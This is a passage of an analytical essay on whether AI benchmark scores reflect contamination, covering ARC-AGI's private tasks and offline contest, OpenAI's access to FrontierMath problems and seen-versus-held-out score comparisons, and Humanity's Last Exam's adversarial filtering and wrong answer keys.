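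Comparing semi-private with private scores would be a better way to find leaks, but ARC Prize can't test a commercial model on the private tasks without sending them to the model's developer, and then they would no longer be private.

### Training on the public tasks

Developers can prepare for the hidden tasks without seeing them. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training set. The set exists for this purpose, though some people saw training on it as cheating. Chollet and colleagues explain that its tasks show solvers the format and all the Core Knowledge they will need.

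OpenAI's use of the set was therefore practice and not contamination, but it still affects how to interpret the score. When ARC Prize published the result, it had not tested o3 without this training and could not say how much the training had helped. The semi-private score showed that the model could solve puzzles outside its training set, but not that it could have done so without training on similar ones.

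### Generating millions of similar puzzles

A thousand training tasks is very little for a language model, so developers make more. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using programs to generate over 2.3 million artificial tasks, then training a model on them with about 200 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. Some programs used symmetry, some used paths across the grid, and others used cellular automata, in which each square changes according to its neighbours.

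This kind of practice weakens Chollet's original design. Nobody can prepare for a particular hidden task, but training on millions of grid puzzles will have covered many of the operations people use to build them, such as moving, rotating, counting and recolouring objects. The hidden task may only require a new combination of these operations.

Some generated puzzles could also have the same rule as a hidden one by coincidence. Under the broad definition that Spiesberger and colleagues used for Olmo 3, they would count as duplicates even though the developer had never seen the hidden puzzle. Keeping the puzzles secret can't prevent this. To estimate how often it happens, someone with access to the hidden puzzles would have to compare them with a developer's training puzzles.

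### Signs that models know the format

Overfitting usually means that a model has learned its training examples in so much detail that it does badly on new ones. A private test set detects this, but Chollet and colleagues describe a newer form that it does not detect. If the hidden tasks are too similar to the public ones, a model trained on enough public material can do well on both and still be poor at unfamiliar kinds of problem. They assert that this is now happening with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

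Their evidence comes from testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons at length. The prompt contained digits and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Yet the model wrote in its reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC-AGI assigns these colours to 3 and 6. Nothing about the digit 3 suggests green, so the model had almost certainly learned the colour code from ARC-AGI material in its training data, and it recognised the puzzle from the layout of the numbers alone.

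This is good evidence that Gemini had trained on public ARC-AGI material, which is unsurprising after six years of papers, code and discussion about the puzzles. It isn't evidence that Gemini had seen any hidden task. Knowing that 3 means green doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule, although a model that has learned the format may also have learned which kinds of rule are common in it. Chollet and colleagues believe this knowledge helps models but say they can't measure by how much. Replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols and seeing how far the scores fall would answer part of that question.

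Chollet and colleagues still regard the ability behind the scores as real, though dependent on how well the training data covers the field. Systems with no training data give a rough idea of what is possible without that coverage. CompressARC, which won third prize for papers in 2025, is a network with 76,000 parameters. It starts from random values for each puzzle and learns from that puzzle alone, by searching for the shortest description of the grids. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

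Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that AlexNot, a program with no neural network, solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 by searching for short programs that turn the inputs into the outputs. AlexNot has no training data to contaminate, although its designers were free to study the public tasks when deciding which patterns it should look for. Some ARC-AGI-2 tasks can therefore be solved without learned knowledge of similar puzzles, but systems like AlexNot score far below the best.

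### The offline competition

The strictest test is the annual ARC Prize competition on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science contests. Teams upload a complete program, including any model it uses, and Kaggle runs it without an internet connection, which excludes commercial models such as GPT and Claude. The program has 12 hours on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors for the 240 tasks in the semi-private and private sets, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026).

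The organisers also have to stop teams from learning about the test through their scores. A team that submits fifty versions of a program and keeps the best one will end up with a version that suits those tasks, even if nobody on the team has seen them. This was a real danger in the 2025 contest, which drew 15,154 submissions from 1,455 teams. Since 2025, ARC Prize has shown teams only their semi-private scores during the contest. It scores programs on the private set once, after the contest closes and the teams have released their code.

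The private ARC-AGI-2 tasks are not perfectly secret, because the organisers have access to them and between two and ten members of the public tried each task when ARC Prize was checking that people could solve it. Chollet and colleagues call the private set "theoretically free from leakage", and a leak would require someone to break the rules.

### The results of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the top three teams' private scores on ARC-AGI-2 were 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%. The winning team, NVARC, was made up of Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget of NVIDIA. They used a model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on Kaggle's machines.

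NVARC prepared the model with many artificial puzzles and then used test-time training, a method that also won in 2024. For each hidden task, the program adjusts the model's parameters to fit the example pairs before attempting the test grid. Such programs often make extra examples by rotating the grids or swapping the colours. On the puzzle with the dots, the model would train briefly on the example pairs until it reliably put yellow squares at the corners of red dots, then do the same on the new grid. Test-time training isn't contamination, because it uses only information in the puzzle itself.

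ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on December 4. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private set, and that four teams passed 85%, the target for the competition's grand prize. Tufa Labs came second. Chen's score is equivalent to solving 109.5 of the 120 tasks, since a task with several test grids can earn partial credit. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also says the score came from the hidden part of the test.

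Faisal broadly attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but doesn't say what the winning systems were trained on. Symbolic reasoning here means searching for an explicit rule or program, as AlexNot does. Case and Danger had already combined the two approaches by adding AlexNot to NVARC's 2025 system. They scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, a modest improvement compared with later gains.

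Entrants in 2026 also had better models to start from. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* calculates that Qwen3.8-27B, an open model almost seven times the size of NVARC's, can write about 62,000 tokens for each test grid within Kaggle's limits, enough to test and reject many possible rules. Such a model can't look anything up when it runs offline, but it can still use what it learned from its huge body of training text, which may well include the public ARC-AGI tasks.

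Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. That is higher than the winning score on the private set in 2025, although the two scores come from different sets of tasks. A score that high therefore doesn't require a large pretrained model, but a small model could still have been trained on generated puzzles.

### What the private scores rule out

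Unless someone leaked the private tasks, Chen's system could not have memorised them, and nobody outside ARC Prize could have reworded them for training. ARC Prize had not sent the tasks to any AI company, so no company could have logged them during an earlier test. The program could not search the web for answers, and Chen could not choose between versions by their private scores. A score of 91.25% under these conditions is very strong evidence against the idea that AI systems can only do well on tests they have already seen.

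The result does not rule out heavy practice. NVARC won in 2025 after training on artificial puzzles, and the 2026 winners could do the same. But such practice was already available in 2025, when it led to 24% on the same private set. The 67-point improvement the next year must have come from something more, such as better practice puzzles, stronger open models or better ways of searching for a rule. Chollet and colleagues predicted in January 2026 that the remaining obstacle to a high score was mainly engineering. If they were also right about the cause, Chen's score may reflect clever design for one kind of puzzle more than a general ability to handle new problems.

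Premise 2 has weaker support for the leading commercial models, because their official scores come from the semi-private set and depend on the companies keeping their agreements. But Chen's result makes a leak less necessary to explain those scores. If a program on four modest graphics processors can solve nine in ten puzzles that no AI company has received, it isn't surprising that much larger models can solve similar ones without having seen them.

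## OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, and the comparison with problems it could not see

ARC Prize has never sent its private puzzles to an AI company. Epoch AI also keeps the FrontierMath problems off the web, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and received most of the problems with their solutions. Premise 2, that the models cannot have seen the questions, is therefore false for OpenAI's models on most of FrontierMath. Epoch AI withheld some problems and solutions, so we can check whether OpenAI's models do worse on them.

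### How FrontierMath works

Professional mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems, and Epoch AI sorted them by difficulty. Tier 1 is roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 graduate level and Tier 3 research level. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, these tiers make up 20%, 40% and 40% of the main set, which originally had 300 problems.

Tier 4 is a later set of 50 harder problems that can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI asked mathematicians to prepare problems that tested a technique from their own research, then invited several dozen of them to a two-day symposium in 2025 to finalise the set. Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting* reports that the mathematicians had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

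Epoch AI published 12 of the 350 problems as samples and kept the other 338 private, 290 from Tiers 1–3 and 48 from Tier 4. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers for data security. Epoch AI had to use Google's own app to test Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but it set the app not to store the conversations or train on them.

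The model can run Python code while it works on a problem. It then submits a short Python function that returns its answer, usually an integer or an exact mathematical expression, within 30 seconds, and a program marks the answer. Guessing scores about 0%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions.

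The program doesn't check the reasoning, so a model gets full marks for a right answer even if it used a method the author did not intend. Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the Tier 4 problems, noted that OpenAI's models had used numerical shortcuts on both, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on another problem, GPT-5.4 Pro apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

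A secret problem can therefore depend on mathematics that anyone can look up. Finding a useful paper isn't contamination, because the paper doesn't contain the problem, and human mathematicians read papers too. This is why Epoch AI allows models to search the web.

### The dispute over OpenAI's role

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 in a paper that did not mention OpenAI's funding. On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the problems, a score that people later disputed. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

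More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems to FrontierMath and promised to keep them confidential. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong complained that Epoch AI had not told these mathematicians about OpenAI's involvement. According to the post, most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* summarises the complaint.

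Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the organisation had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch, and Besiroglu thought it should have pushed harder for permission to tell the contributors. Besiroglu confirmed that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them.

Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI also admitted that the contract would have allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, though it could not yet name the company in public.

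The clarification also revealed that Epoch AI was still finalising the held-out set, 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing the model on this set. So when OpenAI announced the 25.2% score, nobody outside the company had checked it on held-out problems.

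Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. The timing makes this plausible for o3, since work on the benchmark began around September 2024 and OpenAI announced the model that December. But his statement covered only those two models. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, OpenAI had had access to many of the problems for more than a year.

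### How access could help without training

Critics pointed out that OpenAI could benefit from the FrontierMath problems without training on them. It could test many versions of a model on the problems and keep the one with the highest score, which would then be partly due to luck. ARC Prize prevents this in its contest by hiding the private scores.

Suppose OpenAI had ten equally good versions of a model, each able to solve about half of the 237 problems in Tiers 1–3 for which OpenAI has solutions. Chance would make their scores vary with a standard deviation of at most 3.2 percentage points, and the best of ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If OpenAI chose the version that scored highest, its score on those problems would be up to 5 points too high on average. This selection would not inflate its score on problems that OpenAI had no way to mark.

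Some AI systems use a second model to judge whether each step of an argument is sound. The solutions could also help a developer improve that second model, because worked solutions to very hard problems are a good way to test it. The questions alone would show a developer which fields and techniques to train its models on.

One FrontierMath contributor, commenting on the essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, thought OpenAI was probably "hill-climbing" on the benchmark, at least indirectly, but gave no direct evidence. Hill-climbing means repeatedly adjusting a system and keeping the changes that raise its score. Another contributor doubted that even a written promise not to train on the benchmark would be reassuring, since outsiders could not easily check it and developers often don't notice that they are training on test data.

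Besiroglu argued in defence that AI companies benefit greatly from uncontaminated tests. A company that trains on its own test can no longer use it to measure progress. Others argued that OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write a similar set of problems. Epoch AI's job advertisement offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, so 300 problems would cost $90,000 to $300,000 in fees, which is very little for OpenAI.

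This is a good reason to think that access to FrontierMath did not make OpenAI's models much better at mathematics, but a weaker reason to trust their FrontierMath scores. If OpenAI had chosen between versions of a model using problems it had bought separately, FrontierMath would still have been an independent test of the chosen version. Choosing versions by their FrontierMath scores can make the chosen version's score too high, although this isn't contamination as defined here, because no test questions enter the training data.

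### Which problems OpenAI has

In 2026 Epoch AI published exact figures for the 338 private problems.

| | Private problems | Questions OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

In Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI withholds only the solutions to 53 problems from OpenAI. This protects the problems better than it would protect ARC-AGI's puzzles, which are easy to solve. But OpenAI could still hire mathematicians to solve the 53 problems, or run a model on them many times and assume that the most common answer is right. Because OpenAI has the questions in both sets, comparing the 53 problems with the 237 whose solutions it has tests only whether having the solutions helps.

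The 20 held-out problems in Tier 4 are a stricter test because Epoch AI did not give OpenAI the questions either. But they are only semi-private, since Epoch AI has to send them to OpenAI's servers to test OpenAI's models. For example, it ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website. GPT-5 Pro had been tested on the same problems the previous year, so all 20 questions had already passed through OpenAI's systems at least once.

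### Scores on the two sets

If the solutions helped OpenAI's models, the models should score higher on the problems OpenAI could see. On Tier 4, all three models for which Epoch AI published separate scores did better on the problems OpenAI could not see.

| Model and tier | Problems OpenAI could see | Held-out problems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 points |
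| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | +10 points |

Epoch AI found "no evidence of over-fitting" in GPT-5.2 Pro's results. Its earlier *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reported no statistically significant difference between the two sets for OpenAI's models.

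If the two sets were equally hard and access made no difference, a split at least as uneven as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur only about 3% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small samples. For GPT-5.4 Pro's Tier 4 result, the figure is about 7%, consistent with Epoch AI's statement that neither of that model's differences is significant.

These two results should not count as independent evidence. Models had solved only 20 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in all of Epoch AI's runs up to then. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of them and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18, so they must have solved at least 13 of the same problems. If the held-out set happened to contain more of the easy problems, both models would have benefited.

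The difference goes the way critics would expect only on Tiers 1–3, where GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the others.

### How large a gap the comparison could detect

Ten points may be just chance. The standard error of a difference measures how much it would vary if the mathematicians had written other problems of the same kind. For two sets of n₁ and n₂ problems, it is approximately

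SE = √(p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂)

where p is the share of problems the model solves. With p = 0.5, n₁ = 237 and n₂ = 53, the standard error is 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points. Most of it comes from the smaller set.

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero, which here means 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4 Pro's difference runs from about −5 to 25 points, so there may be no gap, or one three times as large as the largest on GSM1k, the private copy of a school arithmetic test.

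The comparison would miss a true gap of 15 points about half the time, because chance would push the measured difference below 15. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a true gap would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 21 points. A true gap of 10 points would be significant only about a quarter of the time. On Tier 4, with 28 and 20 problems, the standard error is around 14 points, so the gap would have to be about 40 points for the same 80% chance.

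The comparison therefore uses too few problems to detect much of what the critics worried about. In the example above, choosing the best of ten versions raised the score by at most 5 points. Reliably detecting even a 10-point gap would require about 390 problems in each set, more than FrontierMath has in total. Running the models more often would reduce the effect of luck in individual attempts but would not add any problems.

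Spiesberger and colleagues found that training Olmo 3 on half of a test improved its score on the other half. If OpenAI's access made its models better at FrontierMath problems in general, their scores would rise on both the problems OpenAI could see and those it could not, and even a much larger comparison between the two sets would not reveal the improvement.

The data are much better suited to testing whether scores collapse without the solutions. Under Premise 1, a model relying on memorised solutions would do almost as badly on the 53 held-out problems as the models before o3, which solved no more than 2% of FrontierMath. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42% of the held-out problems (95% confidence interval roughly 29% to 55%). It also solved 11 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI had never given to OpenAI outside a test. Memorised solutions cannot explain most of that progress, even if they added some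 points to the total.

### Why the two sets may not be equally hard

A difference in scores between the two sets measures the effect of access only if the sets are equally hard. Epoch AI was still finalising the held-out set for Tiers 1–3 when OpenAI already had many of the other problems, so the two sets could easily differ in their mix of topics and tiers.

A small difference in the mixture would be enough to explain the 10 points. The figures in this table are invented, but the two sets together have about the same proportion of each tier as the real benchmark.

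| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score in each tier | 80% | 55% | 30% | |
| Make-up of the set OpenAI could see | 22% | 42% | 36% | 51.5% |
| Make-up of the held-out set | 10% | 30% | 60% | 42.5% |

This model does equally well on seen and unseen problems within each tier, but it scores 9 points lower on the held-out set only because that set has more Tier 3 problems. Publishing separate scores for each tier would remove this source of error, though the groups would be even smaller.

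Faulty problems may also have affected the two sets unequally. All the scores in the comparison come from the original version of FrontierMath, before Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in June 2026. But wrong answers in the answer key could help detect contamination, because a model is unlikely to reproduce one unless it has seen the key or makes the same mistake as the problem's author. If OpenAI's models often matched wrong answers on the problems OpenAI could see, that would be strong evidence that they had memorised those answers.

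On Tier 4, the held-out problems were probably easier. Seeing a problem in advance shouldn't make a model worse at it, so the alternative is that OpenAI's models were lucky on the held-out set. Easier held-out problems could also hide an effect of contamination. As with GSM1k, the measured difference is the effect of contamination, G, plus the extra difficulty of the unseen set, D, which is negative if that set is easier. For GPT-5.2 Pro,

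−32 = G + D

If the held-out problems were easier by 32 points, G is zero. If they were easier by 45 points, G is 13, which means access helped the model. A higher score on the held-out problems therefore doesn't rule out contamination.

### Testing other companies' models on the same split

The best way to estimate D is to test models from other companies on the same two sets. Those companies have only the 12 public samples, so neither set should be familiar to their models. Subtracting the other model's difference from the OpenAI model's gives

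G = (S(seen) − S(unseen)) for OpenAI's model − (S(seen) − S(unseen)) for the other model

where "seen" and "unseen" refer to what OpenAI could see. Suppose a Google model solved 20% of the first set and 50% of the second. Its difference would be −30 points, almost the same as GPT-5.2 Pro's −32, so G would be −2 and access would appear to have made no difference. If the Google model instead solved 10% and 55%, its difference would be −45 and G would be 13. As in any such subtraction, the two models should be about equally strong.

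Models from different companies tend to solve the same problems, which makes this method more precise. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that models had together solved 165 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. It divided its runs into six groups, mostly by model, and 140 of the 165 problems were solved in at least two groups. When two models' results overlap this much, a set that happens to be easy for one is usually easy for the other, so subtraction removes much of the luck. If the correlation between the models' results on individual problems were 0.7, the standard error for Tiers 1–3 would fall from 7.6 to about 5.9 points.

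OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was an exception to the overlap, solving 14 problems that no other model in the count had solved. Epoch AI attributed this to the model's web search tool. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think could also search the web, but Epoch AI had only one run of it, compared with 16 of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath is another possible explanation, especially as OpenAI carried out the 16 runs itself and Epoch AI only marked them.

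Checking how many of the 14 problems OpenAI has the solutions to would help a little. It has the solutions to 82% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, so by chance we should expect 11 or 12 of the 14 to be among them. All 14 would be among them about 6% of the time even if having the solutions made no difference.

Epoch AI could compare companies properly, since it has tested models from Google and xAI on the same problems, but its reports on them give only total scores. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 29% on Tiers 1–3, a record at the time. Google commissioned that evaluation, and Epoch AI kept editorial control over it. OpenAI's GPT-5 also reached 29% when Epoch AI gave it ten times the usual number of tokens. On Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro beat Deep Think by one problem.

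Google's Gemini 3 Pro later scored 38% on Tiers 1–3 and 19% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI. The Tier 4 score equalled the record that stood until GPT-5.2 Pro took the test. Google therefore kept up with OpenAI, even though it had 12 sample problems and OpenAI had hundreds of solutions. The test conditions were not identical, so small differences between the models' scores mean little, but access like OpenAI's was clearly not necessary for rapid progress on FrontierMath.

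The corrected benchmark has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, including the public samples. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* confirms that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, but gives no separate scores for the held-out part.

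## Questions kept because models failed them, and wrong answer keys

Premise 4 is that scores rose because the models improved, not because of how people built or ran the tests. Even if no question leaks, organisers can distort the scores by keeping only questions that current models fail, or by marking answers with a key that contains mistakes. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did both, and Epoch AI found errors in many FrontierMath problems too.

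### How experts wrote Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised the exam with Scale AI. Nature published the peer-reviewed account, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026). Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions wrote questions. Most of these writers were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could be a co-author of the paper.

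Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. The other questions range from chemistry to classics, and one asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options. The others need a short, exact answer, and another language model checks it against the answer key.

Before contributors could submit a question, several leading models tried to answer it. If the models got it right, the contributor had to change it or write another. A multiple-choice question passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve these, which left about 6,000 candidates. The organisers and expert reviewers chose the final questions from those.

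Phan and colleagues first released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025 with 3,000 questions. They invited the public to report mistakes until March 21 and settled on 2,500 questions on April 3, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search engine, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

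### Whether it is a hidden test

Anyone can download the 2,500 questions with their answers. Each entry includes a canary string, a unique marker that developers can search for to remove the exam from their training data. This doesn't work if developers don't search for the string, or for copies that leave it out.

Texas A&M (2026), where one contributor works, describes most of the exam's questions as hidden. The organisers do have a private set, and later added a second from new submissions. But Phan and colleagues don't report the size of either set or any scores on them, so we can't yet learn anything about contamination from them, however large they are.

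"Humanity's Last Exam" lists models released after the exam separately in its results table, because their developers could have seen the questions. The earlier models scored between 2.7% and 8.5%. Premise 2, that the models cannot have seen the questions, is therefore true only of models with very low scores. All the high scores come from models whose developers could have trained on the exam, so it is much weaker evidence against the contamination objection than the private ARC-AGI puzzles.

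### Models that find the answers online

A model that never trained on the exam may still find the answers during the test if it can search the web. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often this happens. They gave 149 of the exam's biology and chemistry questions to Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba model that searches the web repeatedly before answering, and recorded the pages it visited.

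The model scored 15.4% without web search and 24.8% with it. On three of the 149 questions, it opened a page that contained both the question and the answer, and it got all three right. Those three account for at most 2 of the 9.4 points gained from searching. Leaked answers could account for slightly more, because the team's detection method found only 83% of the leaks that people found on another test. The model could find the answers to nearly a quarter of MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions.

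Wang and colleagues put the inflation on Humanity's Last Exam higher, at up to 4 points. That matches the difference between the model's overall score and its 20.8% on the 77 questions where the search results contained no suspicious addresses, such as those of Hugging Face or exam-preparation sites. The estimate assumes that the other 72 questions were as hard as these 77. The model scored 29.2% on those 72, but the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points. A suspicious address in the search results also doesn't mean that the model read an answer there, so the count of three leaked answers is better evidence.

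Benchmark organisers can't rule out this problem in advance, because it depends on what a particular model does in a particular run. *Benchmark Contamination* therefore recommends checking the transcript of every run.

### Why adversarial selection lowers the first scores

Adversarial selection means keeping a question only if current models fail it. The first scores on such a test will be too low, because a model's failure is partly bad luck.

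Suppose experts write 1,000 questions. A model can never solve 500 of them and has a 30% chance of solving each of the other 500, so it would score about 15% on the whole set. The organisers let the model try each question once and delete the ones it gets right, about 150 in total. That leaves about 850 questions, of which the model can never solve 500 and has a 30% chance of solving each of the other 350. If the model then takes the test, it should get about 105 of the 850 right, or 12.4%.

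The model has not changed since it scored zero on these 850 questions during the screening, so its 12.4% only looks like progress. That score is also lower than the 15% it would have scored on all the questions the experts wrote.

The effect grows if the organisers keep only questions that the model fails several times in a row, as the table shows.

| Failed attempts needed to keep a question | Expected score on the remaining questions |
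|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 12.4% |
| 3 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 4.3% |

For one round of screening, the expected score is

S = μ − σ² / (1 − μ)

where μ is the model's average chance of solving a question and σ² is the variance of that chance between questions. In the example, μ is 0.15 and σ² is 0.0225, which gives 0.124. If the model had the same 15% chance on every question, σ² would be zero and the screening would not affect its score at all. The effect is largest when a model always solves some questions and never solves the others, since it would then score 0% on the ones that remain.

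The choice of screening models also matters. A second model that would also score 15% on the original 1,000 questions, but whose successes are unrelated to the first model's, would still score 15% on the questions that remain. After five rounds of screening against the first model, the second would appear more than three times as good, although the two are equally able. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so the difference would usually be smaller.

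Phan and colleagues acknowledge that models' low initial scores were partly by design. They warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress, because models sometimes guess right on questions they failed before.

Humanity's Last Exam reports figures that suggest its filter, which kept only questions the models failed, had a large effect. Only 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts produced such a question, so more than 80% failed. This is not any single model's score, since several models tried each question and the attempts may include many versions of the same one. But experts trying to write questions too hard for AI usually failed at first. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on the finished exam, and it would surely have done much better on typical graduate-level questions.

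Adversarial selection can exaggerate the first part of the rise in scores, but it can't explain how later models reached high scores. A model that gets 40% has answered about 1,000 of the 2,500 questions correctly, and the 2024 filter did not make those questions any easier. The more serious mistake was to treat the first scores as a measure of how far AI was behind human experts.

### How the filter collected wrong answers

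A filter that keeps the questions models fail also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key. The models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, and their answers never match a wrong key. The filter then keeps the 190 sound questions the models missed and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of questions with a wrong key rises from 5% to 21%.

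Careful reviewing could have removed these questions, but Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to check every solution in full, since many were very specialised. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

Some mistakes were basic. One question described a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye, and asked where the damage was. The answer key listed the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The right answer is the midbrain, where the nerve begins, so a model that answered correctly would have been marked wrong.

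### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

The organisers audited the questions twice before the final release. Each time, they asked students from leading American universities to solve 200 questions in full, then discussed every suspected mistake with the question's author until they agreed. They used the first audit to find and fix common kinds of bad question. After the second, they estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. With a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 20%.

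In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, published a much worse result for the exam's biology and chemistry questions. It used AI analysis and human review to check the answers against the scientific literature. The Decoder reports that FutureHouse found about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading and released a smaller set of checked questions.

The organisers replied with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found a disagreement rate of about 18%. They argued that FutureHouse's figure was higher because one critical reviewer was enough to reject a question. Counting their own results that way raised their rate to 25%. In several cases, one reviewer knew an important fact that the others had missed, such as a result in a decades-old paper.

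They also pointed out that some answers come from the contributors' own experiments and don't appear in the literature, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. The argument for using several reviewers is convincing and explains most of the difference between the two figures, though even the lower figure, 18%, means that nearly one answer in five is in dispute. The argument about unpublished experiments is weaker, because if outsiders can't check an answer, they can't tell whether a model that disagrees with it is wrong.

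In *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts checked all 2,500 questions, along with their answers and worked solutions, and compared each answer with eight attempts by each of several leading models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions they thought they could repair, two independent teams proposed corrections and another group of experts made the final decision, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain because the experts disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge to decide.

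Some of the 1,143 revisions correct only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. Zhai and colleagues therefore compared the models' scores on the questions where they had changed the question itself or the answer. The table gives percentages for the text-only part of the exam.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
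|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

We can use these scores to estimate the share of text questions that had a fault serious enough for experts to change the question or answer. All of the gain comes from the changed questions, so their share of the exam is the gain on the whole exam divided by the gain on those questions. This is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, for GPT-5.2, and between 24% and 29% for the other models. The estimate of about a quarter is closer to FutureHouse's figure than to the organisers' 15.4%, although the audits used different standards.

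The corrected questions were also easier than the rest. Grok 4.1 Fast solved 43% of them but only about 24% of the questions the team left unchanged. We would expect this if many faulty questions got through the filter because their answer keys were wrong, not because they were hard.

Another possible reason is that the team used AI models to suggest some of the corrections, which may have made the new answers more like the ones models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, but the corrected scores could still be somewhat too high. However, the unchanged questions include the 689 uncertain ones, and wrong keys among those would make the scores too low.

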